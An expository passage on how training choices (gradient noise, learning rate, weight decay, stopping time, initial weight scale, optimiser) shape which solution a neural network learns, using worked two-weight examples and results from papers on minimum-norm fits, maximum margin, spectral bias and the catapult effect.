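# How gradient noise, learning rate, weight decay and stopping time shape what a neural network learns

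## Training a network that could fit its data in many ways

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs takes in three colour values for each pixel, or 30,000 numbers for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, and returns a number near 0 for a dog or near 1 for a cat. Training searches for weights that make the network do this well on a collection of labelled examples. A large network usually has many such sets of weights, which give the same answers on the training pictures but can give different answers on new ones.

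The training procedure helps determine which set of weights the network ends up with. Engineers must choose how many examples to use for each adjustment, how far to move the weights each time, how strongly to pull them towards zero, and when to stop. They often make these choices for speed or stability, but each one can also change what the network learns.

### Loss, gradient and the update rule

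The loss L(w) is a number that measures how badly a network with weights w fits the training data. A common choice is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, but a low loss is not the final aim. As Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a network could memorise every training point and still fail on new data, so practitioners judge it on a separate test set.

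The gradient ∇L(w) is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope and repeats:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Computing the exact gradient requires going through the whole training set at every step, so in practice each step uses a random minibatch of B examples. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. One pass through the training set is an epoch. For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained networks on 50,000 images of handwritten digits with minibatches of 100, so an epoch took 500 steps. The minibatch gradient, g_B(w), differs from the full-batch gradient by an amount that depends on which examples were drawn. This difference is the gradient noise.

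Weight decay adds a pull towards zero. The full update for SGD is then

w ← w − η (g_B(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ) w − η g_B(w)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step multiplies every weight by 0.99995 before applying the gradient of the loss. Since λw is the gradient of (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, SGD with weight decay is equivalent to SGD on the loss plus this penalty. The two methods differ for other optimisers.

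### Fitting random labels

A network is overparameterised when it has enough weights to fit its training data in many different ways. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how flexible such a network can be in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a version of the Inception image network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The network had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every photograph. They then replaced every label with a random one, so a dog might be labelled "airplane", and trained the same network again without changing the learning rate or anything else in the procedure.

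| Labels | Random crops | Weight decay | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | 100.0 | 89.05 |
| True | yes | no | 100.0 | 89.31 |
| True | no | yes | 100.0 | 86.03 |
| True | no | no | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Random | no | no | 100.0 | 9.78 |

The network fitted the random labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was necessarily no better than guessing. It needed several passes over the data before it began to fit the labels, but training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true ones. Inception also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, a larger version reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

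It is no surprise that such weights exist, because Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in Inception. The experiment also shows that ordinary training finds such weights easily.

This undercuts the standard account of why learning works. Classical statistical theory bounds the gap between error on the training data and error on new data by the capacity of the model class, roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. If a class is too rigid to fit noise, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. The account can't be saved by supposing that the architecture can express nearly anything but training reaches only a small, well-behaved subset. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) call this idea effective capacity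 in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why it doesn't help in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the reachable subset were small, the gap would be small on random labels too, and the network's training error would have been near 90% instead of zero.

Both of the unregularised runs in the table fit their training data perfectly, so a perfect fit does not explain generalisation. Nor does anything else the two runs share, including the architecture and optimiser, explain it alone. Any preference the training procedure has can help only when the data suit it. Even the random-label run retains some trace of the data, since *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that the principal directions of the weights align with those of the input images, and that this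 can speed up later training on real labels.

In the table, weight decay changed Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a third of a percentage point, and in one case lowered it. Architecture mattered far more. A plain network of three fully connected layers, with slightly more weights than Inception, also fitted the true labels perfectly but reached only 52.39% on the test set. Weight decay and stopping time mattered more on ImageNet. Weight decay alone raised test accuracy there from 59.80% to 67.18%, while the unregularised network's accuracy peaked at 63.16% during training. This peak slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping because it was picked using the test set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisers such as weight decay can improve generalisation but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

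Two years earlier, Neyshabur and colleagues had found a similar puzzle by varying network size. On the handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet test error kept falling as they added more, even with no explicit regulariser. They suggested that the optimisation was biased towards solutions of low complexity, perhaps low norm. They also replaced SGD with conjugate gradient, a full-batch method, and saw almost identical behaviour, so the bias did not depend on minibatches, at least in these small networks.

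### A problem with two weights

The steering is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand. Let the model predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the training set consist of one example: the input (1, 2) with the correct answer 5. A perfect fit requires

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

One equation cannot fix two unknowns, and every point on this line has zero loss. Take the loss to be ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Its gradient is

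∇L(w) = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2)

The bracket is a single number, the current error, so the gradient always points along (1, 2) or directly against it. If training starts at (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the initial error is −5, and the first step goes to (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5. The second step goes to (0.75, 1.5), where the prediction is 3.75. Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, 2), whose squared norm is 1 + 4 = 5.

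The weights (5, 0) fit the example just as well, with a squared norm of 25. Gradient descent from zero cannot reach them because it moves along only one direction, and they do not lie along it. The two solutions give the same output on the training input, but on the new input (1, 0), the solution found by gradient descent predicts 1 while (5, 0) predicts 5.

The procedure found (1, 2), which is the smallest perfect fit. Any other perfect fit equals (1, 2) plus a vector that leaves the prediction on the training input unchanged. Such a vector is perpendicular to (1, 2), so by Pythagoras adding it increases the length. For example, (5, 0) is (1, 2) + (4, −2), and its squared length is 5 + 20 = 25. Zhang and colleagues give the general version for linear models with more weights than examples. Every SGD step adds a multiple of some training input, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted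 sum of the training inputs. When the inputs are linearly independent, only one such sum fits all the labels, and it is the fit with the smallest norm. For classifiers, the corresponding result concerns the margin between the classes.

The solution that training reaches depends partly on the starting point. At (4, −2), the initial prediction is again 0 and the loss is the same as before, but the same update rule now ends at (5, 0).

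### Inductive bias, explicit and implicit

The data don't favour 1 over 5 as the answer for (1, 0), so the choice between them came from inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner arrive at one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. The idea is older than deep learning. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the examples. The term is not a criticism, since a learner without any bias would have no way to choose an answer for a new input.

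Gradient descent finds the smallest-norm fit in this setting, but whether that fit generalises well depends on the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the claim that simple fits generalise. Classical theory has theorems that connect a small model class to a small gap between training and test error, but they know of no comparable theorem for a property of an individual solution, such as low norm. They also point out that any such property depends on how the problem is written down. The two-weight model illustrates this. If the second feature is recorded in units ten times larger, the training input becomes (1, 0.2) and the smallest-norm fit becomes roughly (4.81, 0.96). The new input (1, 0) is the same in either unit, yet the prediction for it rises from 1 to 4.81. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on handwritten digits, a preprocessing step halved the test error of a minimum-norm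 fit, from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

Bias can enter training through explicit or implicit regularisation. Explicit regularisation is a term that someone adds to the objective, such as the weight-decay penalty. With λ = 0.1, the two-weight problem has a single best answer, (0.98, 1.96), which predicts 4.90 on the training example. The penalty makes the fit slightly less accurate, but training now reaches the same answer from any starting point, including (4, −2). Implicit regularisation is a preference that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss. Plain gradient descent from zero is the standard example. It fits the data exactly, and the answer it reaches depends on where training starts.

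Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, describe explicit and implicit regularisation with one formula by writing each training step as −η∇(L + R). For an explicit regulariser, R is known. For an implicit one, they look for an R that would explain how training departs from the minimum of the loss. If training on the two-weight problem stops after the first step, at (0.5, 1), the negative gradient of the loss is still (2.5, 5). A weight penalty with λ = 5 would exactly cancel that gradient, so stopping there has the same result as training with a strong penalty. The method recovers this kind of effect in linear regression, and the researchers have also used it on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

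However, it does not detect a choice between perfect fits. If training in the same example runs on to (1, 2), the gradient of the loss is zero, so R has nothing to balance and its estimate is zero too, although the procedure has still selected one fit out of infinitely many. Sterkenburg and colleagues would reserve "regularisation" for cases where the learner gives up some fit, and speak only of "inductive bias" where it chooses between equally good fits. Most of the literature uses "implicit regularisation" for both, so the reader has to check which one a given result concerns.

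### From SGD to the optimisers behind language models

Much of the theory concerns plain SGD, or full-batch gradient descent on small models. Developers mostly train language models with Adam or one of its descendants. Adam also works from minibatch gradients, but it keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and updates by

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

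where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The standard version also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) The division gives each weight its own effective learning rate: a weight with consistently large gradients takes smaller steps than SGD would give it, relative to the others.

Dividing by √v is enough to change the solution. In the two-weight problem, the second component of the gradient is always twice the first, and the division cancels this factor of two. Adam therefore moves both weights by equal amounts, along (1, 1). If the learning rate shrinks so that the steps settle, Adam ends at (1.67, 1.67). This solution also fits the example perfectly, but it predicts 1.67 for (1, 0), whereas gradient descent's solution predicts 1. A theorem about which solution SGD reaches therefore does not automatically apply to Adam, even with two weights and one data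 point.

The four settings examined below are gradient noise, learning rate, weight decay and stopping time. In the two-weight problem, only weight decay and stopping time can change where gradient descent from zero ends up. Any learning rate small enough for the steps to settle leads to (1, 2), and there is no gradient noise because there is only one training example. In a larger linear problem that the model can fit exactly, noisy steps are still sums of training inputs, so the noise changes the path training takes but not the solution it reaches. Zhang and colleagues note that in a linear model the loss has the same curvature at every perfect fit. In a network with hidden layers, the weights multiply one another and the curvature differs from one fit to the next, so the learning rate and the noise can affect which fit training reaches.

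## The solutions plain gradient descent prefers

In the two-weight problem, gradient descent from (0, 0) ended at the smallest perfect fit, and the same holds for any linear regression with more weights than examples. Related preferences appear in classifiers and simple networks. All of these preferences exist even without minibatches, weight decay or early stopping.

### Linear regression

Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the correct answers in a vector y. The loss ½‖Xw − y‖² has the gradient Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any part of w that is perpendicular to all the inputs therefore keeps its starting value. If the inputs are linearly independent and the learning rate is small enough for the steps to settle, training from w₀ ends at

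w∞ = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀)

This is the perfect fit closest to w₀. If training starts at zero, it is the perfect fit with the smallest norm. In the two-weight problem, where XXᵀ equals 5, the formula gives (5, 0) for a start at (4, −2), as before.

Training fits some directions in the data much sooner than others. Along a direction in which X has singular value σ (a measure of how strongly the inputs vary that way), each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ησ². The two-weight problem has σ² = 5, so with η = 0.1 each step halves the error. A direction with σ² = 0.1 needs 69 steps for the same reduction.

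### Classifiers and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that has no minimum at finite weights. With labels y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y wᵀx is positive when the classification is correct. If the data are separable, meaning that some w classifies every training example correctly, then scaling up that w always lowers the loss without changing any classification. The weights therefore grow without limit, so "smallest norm" cannot describe where they end up, but the classifications depend only on their direction.

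Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. Let ŵ be the shortest vector with y wᵀx ≥ 1 on every training example. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The result holds from any starting point, since the growing first term eventually swamps whatever the weights were at the beginning. Least squares, by contrast, never forgets its start.

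This happens because the loss has an exponential tail, so an example that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin contributes very little gradient. If two examples have margins u = 1 and u = 3, their contributions to the gradient are roughly in the ratio e⁻¹ to e⁻³, or about 7 to 1. Once the weights are five times longer, the margins are 5 and 15, and the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. Late in training, nearly all the movement in the weights comes from the examples nearest the boundary, which determine the maximum-margin separator.

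Convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and the final one shrinks only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold and merely halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues offer this as a reason why training can keep improving a classifier after it has fitted every example. They illustrate it with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained by SGD with momentum and without weight decay:

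| Epoch | Training error (%) | Validation error (%) | Validation loss | Norm of last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 12.4 | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 9.1 | 0.77 | 20.3 |
| 2000 | 0 | 8.92 | 1.01 | 25.9 |
| 4000 | 0 | 8.9 | 1.18 | 27.54 |

The validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls. According to the theory, this happens because growing weights make the model more confident about every example, which raises the loss on the ones it gets wrong. The evidence that the growing margin helps is weaker. Nearly all the improvement in validation error came before epoch 400, and the next 3,600 epochs lowered it by only a fifth of a percentage point. The theorem also covers only linear models, or a single layer of a network once the pattern of active units has stopped changing, and not the joint training of all the layers.

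The choice of optimiser also affects which solution training finds. In two-dimensional experiments, gradient descent with momentum still converged to the maximum-margin direction, and SGD behaved similarly. Adam separated the data but did not converge to that direction, even after two million epochs.

### How the size of the initial weights changes the answer

In a linear model trained on squared loss, the initialization affects the solution only through the starting coefficients. When weights multiply one another, their initial scale also matters. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out this effect exactly for a diagonal linear network. The network predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient is a difference of squares, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and training adjusts u and v. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, so β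 starts at zero whatever α is. The network can represent the same functions as linear regression.

The gradient for each weight is now proportional to the weight itself, so weights grow by multiplication. With infinitesimally small steps on the two-weight problem, Woodworth and colleagues' formula becomes

β₁ = 2α² sinh(s),  β₂ = 2α² sinh(2s)

where s starts at zero and changes until β₁ + 2β₂ = 5. For small s, sinh(s) is close to s, while for large s it grows exponentially. If α is large, a small s is enough to fit the example, the coefficients stay in the ratio 1 to 2, and training ends near (1, 2). If α is small, s has to become large and β₂ leaves β₁ far behind.

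| Initial weight α | Solution (β₁, β₂) | Prediction for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 0.02 |

As α approaches zero, the answer approaches (0, 2.5), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. Such fits tend to be sparse, with most coefficients at zero. For any α in between, the solution minimises a penalty that Woodworth and colleagues write down explicitly:

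Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²),  q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

The function q(z) behaves like z²/4 near zero and like |z| log|z| when |z| is large, so Q moves from a squared norm towards a sum of absolute values as α shrinks.

The preference for sparsity can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the truth is sparse. If only r of d coefficients are nonzero, the small-α solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise, while the large-α solution needs on the order of d. For r = 5 and d = 10,000, that is about 46 against 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The theorem does not guarantee this advantage if the truth is not sparse. Small initial weights also slow training, because the gradient approaches zero as the weights do. Reaching the sparse limit can require an exponentially small α in this two-layer model, but only a polynomially small one in the versions with three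 or more layers.

The implicit preference of a network can differ from familiar regularisers. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the penalty that would result if gradient descent found the perfect fit nearest to its start, now measured in u and v, and showed that it is similar to the actual penalty but not the same. An explicit penalty on the squared weights does not reproduce the effect at greater depth either. For a diagonal network with D layers, it would favour a small sum of |βᵢ|^(2/D), whereas gradient descent on squared loss from a tiny start favours a small sum of |βᵢ| at every depth.

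Woodworth and colleagues then tested the effect of the initial weights' scale on handwritten digits, using SGD on a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units. They multiplied a standard random initialisation by α and tuned the learning rate separately for each value. Every network reached 100% training accuracy, but test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, on fixed random features, gave 2.7%. This fits the theory of the kernel or lazy regime, in which large initial weights need to move relatively little, so the features they compute hardly change and the network behaves like a linear model on those features. The standard initialisation, α = 1, gave good test error and lay close to the edge of that regime.

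### Simple structure comes first

Many of the same models also fit simple structure before complicated structure. The clearest case is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row with nothing nonlinear between them. Suppose such a network has to learn a target matrix. The singular value decomposition splits the target into separate patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, restate a result by Saxe and colleagues for two layers. If the layers start balanced and aligned with the modes, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the amount w of a mode that the network has learned obeys

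dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

Growth is slow while w is small, speeds up, and levels off at s. If two modes with strengths 4 and 1 both start at 0.01, the strong mode is half learned at time 0.75, when the weak one has reached 4% of its final value. The weak mode is half learned at time 2.3. With smaller initial weights, the gap between these times widens, and the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. During each plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction.

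A one-layer model trained on the same data obeys dw/dt = s − w, so it has half learned both modes at time 0.69. The order in the two-layer network therefore comes from multiplying weights, since nothing in the inputs makes one mode faster to learn. Corlouer and colleagues found that SGD learns the modes in the same order, but more slowly.

Related behaviour appears in nonlinear networks. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) conjectures that SGD learns suitable targets in sequence, moving from one saddle to the next. The paper defines a target's "leap", which measures how large a jump in complexity the hardest stage requires, and conjectures that training time grows as the input dimension raised to a power set by the leap. It proves a version of this for two-layer networks under technical assumptions about how SGD runs.

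For functions of continuous inputs, simplicity can mean low frequency. The gap between the current network and its final fit can be written as a sum of waves. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias as the coefficients of the low-frequency waves shrinking faster than those of the high-frequency waves. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Minibatch noise could not have caused this, because they used full-batch gradient descent. They explain it partly by the larger weights that high frequencies need, which gradient descent builds up only gradually. The weight norms did rise as the network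 fitted the higher frequencies.

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that, for shallow, very wide networks, the time to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k², so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long. Rahaman and colleagues added a high-frequency wave to the labels of handwritten digits and found that the network came closest to the clean labels early in training, before it had fitted the wave. This is one argument for early stopping, but learning simple features first does harm when those features are misleading.

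In classification, a cruder measure of simplicity is how well a linear classifier accounts for what the network does. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much a network's answers reveal about the correct label beyond what a linear classifier's answers reveal. If they reveal nothing more, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success. One task was to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network had just matched the best linear performance, a linear classifier explained 80% of its success, measured as information about the label. A random classifier equally informative about the label explained 31%. Later in training, the network outperformed the linear classifier but kept the part of its success that the linear classifier explained, even after fitting every training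 example.

On that task, Nakkiran and colleagues searched for the linear classifier that best matched the network, and this search probably exaggerates the contrast with the random classifier. The pattern was similar on their other tasks, which needed no search because each had a unique best linear classifier. The finding shows only that, early in training, some linear classifier gets right most of the inputs that the network gets right. The network's decision boundary need not be a straight line at that stage.

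The simplest network doesn't necessarily generalise best. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) confirmed spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. But on CIFAR-10, changes that raised test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near examples of each class.

### How much belongs to the architecture

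Gradient descent is not the only source of these preferences. The 2019 work on convergence rates shows that two-layer networks without bias terms (the constants added to each unit's input) cannot represent odd frequencies, so no optimiser could learn them. When Rahaman and colleagues perturbed the weights of trained networks in random directions, the high-frequency parts of the function decayed much sooner than the low-frequency parts. This suggests that high-frequency functions occupy a smaller volume of weight space, so a procedure that picked weights at random would seldom find them either.

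This suggests separating the effects of the optimiser and the architecture by drawing random weights, keeping only the draws that fit the training data, and comparing them with trained networks. For the two-weight problem, we can make this comparison without an experiment. If we draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep only the draws on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, they scatter around (1, 2), and their predictions for the input (1, 0) average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.89. Gradient descent started from the same normal distribution moves each starting point to the nearest point on the line, which produces exactly the same distribution of solutions. In this problem, gradient descent therefore adds no preference beyond those of the model and the random weights. In a nonlinear network, the two distributions need not match.

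Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, trained nonlinear networks repeatedly from random starts and recorded how often each set of answers on the test inputs occurred. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same answers. The two probabilities correlated strongly, and random sampling already favoured simple functions with low error. They conclude that the architecture is the main source of good generalisation and that the optimiser and its settings have smaller effects. Their estimate for random weights relies on a Gaussian-process approximation, which is exact only in the limit of infinitely wide networks.

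Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided that approximation by searching without gradients. One of their methods guessed random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. With few training examples, these networks were about as accurate on test data as networks trained by SGD. The method is hard to extend to more examples because random guesses rarely fit them all. If every labelling were equally likely, a random network would fit 10 two-class examples about once in a thousand tries and 30 examples about once in a billion.

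Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also worked with small samples but varied the size of the network. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but randomly sampled networks did not improve with width, so Peleg and Hein attribute the gain to SGD rather than the architecture. Deeper networks generalised worse in both cases, and in a similar way, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. The width result conflicts with the view of Chiang and colleagues that the choice of optimiser matters little.

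Woodworth and colleagues' digit experiment is another reason to think that training contributes something. In a network of rectified linear units (which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise) with no bias terms, multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes a classification. The scale of the random weights therefore does not affect which classifiers random sampling finds. Yet changing the scale of SGD's starting weights changed test error from about 1.4% to 2.4%. A strong correlation between sampled and trained networks does not rule out differences of that size, and a percentage point is a large share of the remaining error on this task.

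Rudoler and colleagues try to measure a training procedure's preference as an equivalent penalty. They first checked the method on deep networks trained with known penalties on the absolute and squared values of the weights. It accurately recovered penalties of intermediate strength. Weak penalties left too little signal, and strong ones pushed so many weights close to zero that the two kinds of penalty became hard to tell apart.

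The results were poorer for dropout, which has no known equivalent penalty in deep networks. The researchers trained classifiers of handwritten digits with different dropout rates, widths and depths, and fitted a penalty on the squared weights to each network. The penalty explained only a small part of the leftover gradient. When they retrained from the same initial weights with the fitted penalty instead of dropout, the networks did not match the originals' test performance. The method can test whether a proposed penalty accounts for a training technique, but someone has to propose the right family of penalties first.

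When plain gradient descent stops early on a linear regression, the remaining gradient can be explained by a penalty that weakens as training continues. At a perfect fit the gradient is zero, so this approach cannot detect a preference for small norms or sparse coefficients. Comparing individual updates with the gradient does not reveal the preference either, because each update is exactly −η∇L. Rudoler and colleagues detected a further effect, which depends on the learning rate, by comparing the steps of gradient descent with the smooth path that infinitely small steps would follow.

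## Learning rate: what finite steps do without any noise

Gradient descent moves in straight segments. With infinitely small steps, the weights would instead follow a smooth curve that heads directly downhill at every point. This curve is the gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

A step with learning rate η corresponds to following the curve for a time η. In the linear two-weight problem, the steps and the curve both run along the same line from (0, 0) to (1, 2). When weights multiply one another, the steps and the curve can end at different perfect fits. Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, so it isolates this effect of the learning rate.

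### The modified loss

In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) calculated how the steps depart from the curve when η is small. They used backward error analysis, a technique from numerical mathematics for finding a slightly altered equation whose exact solution passes through the points an approximate method produces.

Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. As the weights move along the gradient flow, the slope under them changes at a rate that depends on H. A Taylor expansion gives their position after a time η:

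w(η) = w − η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L + terms of order η³

A gradient descent step goes to w − η∇L, so it lacks the term in η². To get a flow that agrees with the step, we add a correction that cancels this term:

dw/dt = −∇L − (η/2) H∇L

Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the right-hand side is the downhill direction of a modified loss:

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

One step of gradient descent differs from gradient flow on the modified loss by an error of order η³, compared with η² for the original loss. The additional term penalises steep slopes, and the penalty is proportional to the learning rate. (A minibatch version also exists, with a further term that depends on the noise.)

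The gradient is zero at every perfect fit, so the penalty is zero there too and does not favour one perfect fit over another. During descent, however, the penalty bends the path towards shallower slopes, which can lead training to a different fit. It does not help training escape from a local minimum because, as Barrett and Dherin show, the local minima of the original loss are also local minima of the modified one.

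The modified loss is one possible description of a step. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023) point out in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* that the calculation determines the correction only at the point where the step begins. Other flows match the step to the same order, and some of them change with each step's starting point. The formula above follows if we require a single equation that holds at every step.

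The approximation also needs a small enough learning rate. Barrett and Dherin give a limit that depends on the size of the gradient near the starting point, but they do not calculate it for real networks. A loss with one weight, L = ½ax², shows how the approximation fails. Its curvature is a, and its minimum is at zero. Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηa at each step, gradient flow multiplies it by e^(−ηa) in the same time, and gradient flow on the modified loss multiplies it by e^(−ηa − (ηa)²/2). With η = 0.1, these factors are:

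| Curvature a | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow on modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 15 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 25 | −1.500 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

At low curvature, the modified loss predicts the result of gradient descent almost exactly. At a = 15, gradient descent jumps over the minimum at each step, which a smooth flow in one dimension cannot do. At a = 25, gradient descent diverges, while the modified loss predicts very fast convergence. Higher-order corrections do not fix these errors, because in this example their series converges only when ηa is below 1.

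### The stability threshold

The factor 1 − ηa also determines whether gradient descent can settle at a minimum. With η = 0.1 and a = 15, the error changes sign and halves at each step. With a = 25, it changes sign and grows by half, so after ten steps it is 58 times as large. The boundary between the two cases is a = 2/η, which here is 20.

With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into independent problems of this kind, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. The direction of greatest curvature becomes unstable first as η increases, so training is stable if the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, is below 2/η. Almost any smooth loss is approximately quadratic near a minimum, so if the sharpness there exceeds 2/η, a small displacement grows and training moves away. The learning rate therefore limits which minima training can settle into, even if the loss is zero at all of them.

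### Two weights that multiply

The smallest loss on which this matters is

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

The example is a network with two layers of one weight each, u and v, trained to return 1 for the input 1. Barrett and Dherin used essentially the same model. The perfect fits lie on the curve uv = 1, where the sharpness is u² + v². The sharpness is lowest at (1, 1), where it equals 2. At (2, 0.5) it is 4.25.

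Let r = uv − 1 be the current error. A step of gradient descent changes the weights by

u ← u − ηrv,  v ← v − ηru

If we square both and subtract, the terms in η cancel and leave an exact rule for how unequal the weights are:

u² − v² ← (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant. Finite steps shrink it whenever the error r is nonzero and η|r| is below √2. This lowers the sharpness of the eventual fit, because on the curve uv = 1 the sharpness equals √((u² − v²)² + 4).

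The effect is already present at stable learning rates. From (2, 0), gradient flow reaches a fit with sharpness 4.47, while gradient descent reaches one with sharpness 4.42 at η = 0.1 and 3.65 at η = 0.4. The stability thresholds for these learning rates are 20 and 5, both above 4.47, so instability does not explain why either run missed the fit that gradient flow finds. The modified loss accounts for this shift when η is small. Its penalty, (η/4)r²(u² + v²), favours small, balanced weights during training and shrinks u² − v² at the same rate as the exact rule, to leading order.

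With η = 0.55, the threshold is 3.64, and the fit at (2, 0.5) is unstable because each step near it multiplies the error by about 1 − 0.55 × 4.25 = −1.34. The table shows gradient descent starting from (2, 0.51), very close to that fit. For each step, the last column gives the sharpness of the perfect fit that gradient flow would reach from there, which has the same value of u² − v².

| Step | Error r | Loss | u² − v² | Sharpness of that fit |
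|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 3.74 | 4.24 |
| 5 | −0.084 | 0.0036 | 3.73 | 4.23 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.049 | 3.57 | 4.09 |
| 13 | −0.542 | 0.147 | 3.09 | 3.68 |
| 16 | 0.301 | 0.045 | 2.46 | 3.17 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.003 | 2.32 | 3.06 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 2.31 | 3.06 |

The loss rises about 700-fold and then falls to zero at roughly (1.64, 0.61). The growing oscillation makes r² large, which balances the weights until the nearby fits are flat enough for the steps to converge. The final sharpness is well below 3.64 because the oscillation was still large when the weights crossed that threshold, and it kept balancing them as it shrank.

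### The catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, call this behaviour the catapult effect. They solved a wider version of the same model, in which u and v are lists of n weights, the output is f = u·v/√n, and the correct answer for the single training example is 0. Their measure of curvature is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. Each step changes the output and the curvature by

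f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

These equations are exact and give three ranges of learning rate, which depend on the initial curvature λ₀. Below 2/λ₀, the output shrinks to zero and a wide network's curvature hardly changes. This is the lazy regime that large initial weights also produce. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output grows at first. The bracket in the second equation is negative, so λ falls, but only slightly until f² becomes comparable to n, which takes a number of steps proportional to log n. The curvature then quickly drops below 2/η, and training converges. Above 4/λ₀, the bracket is positive, the curvature and the output grow together, and training diverges.

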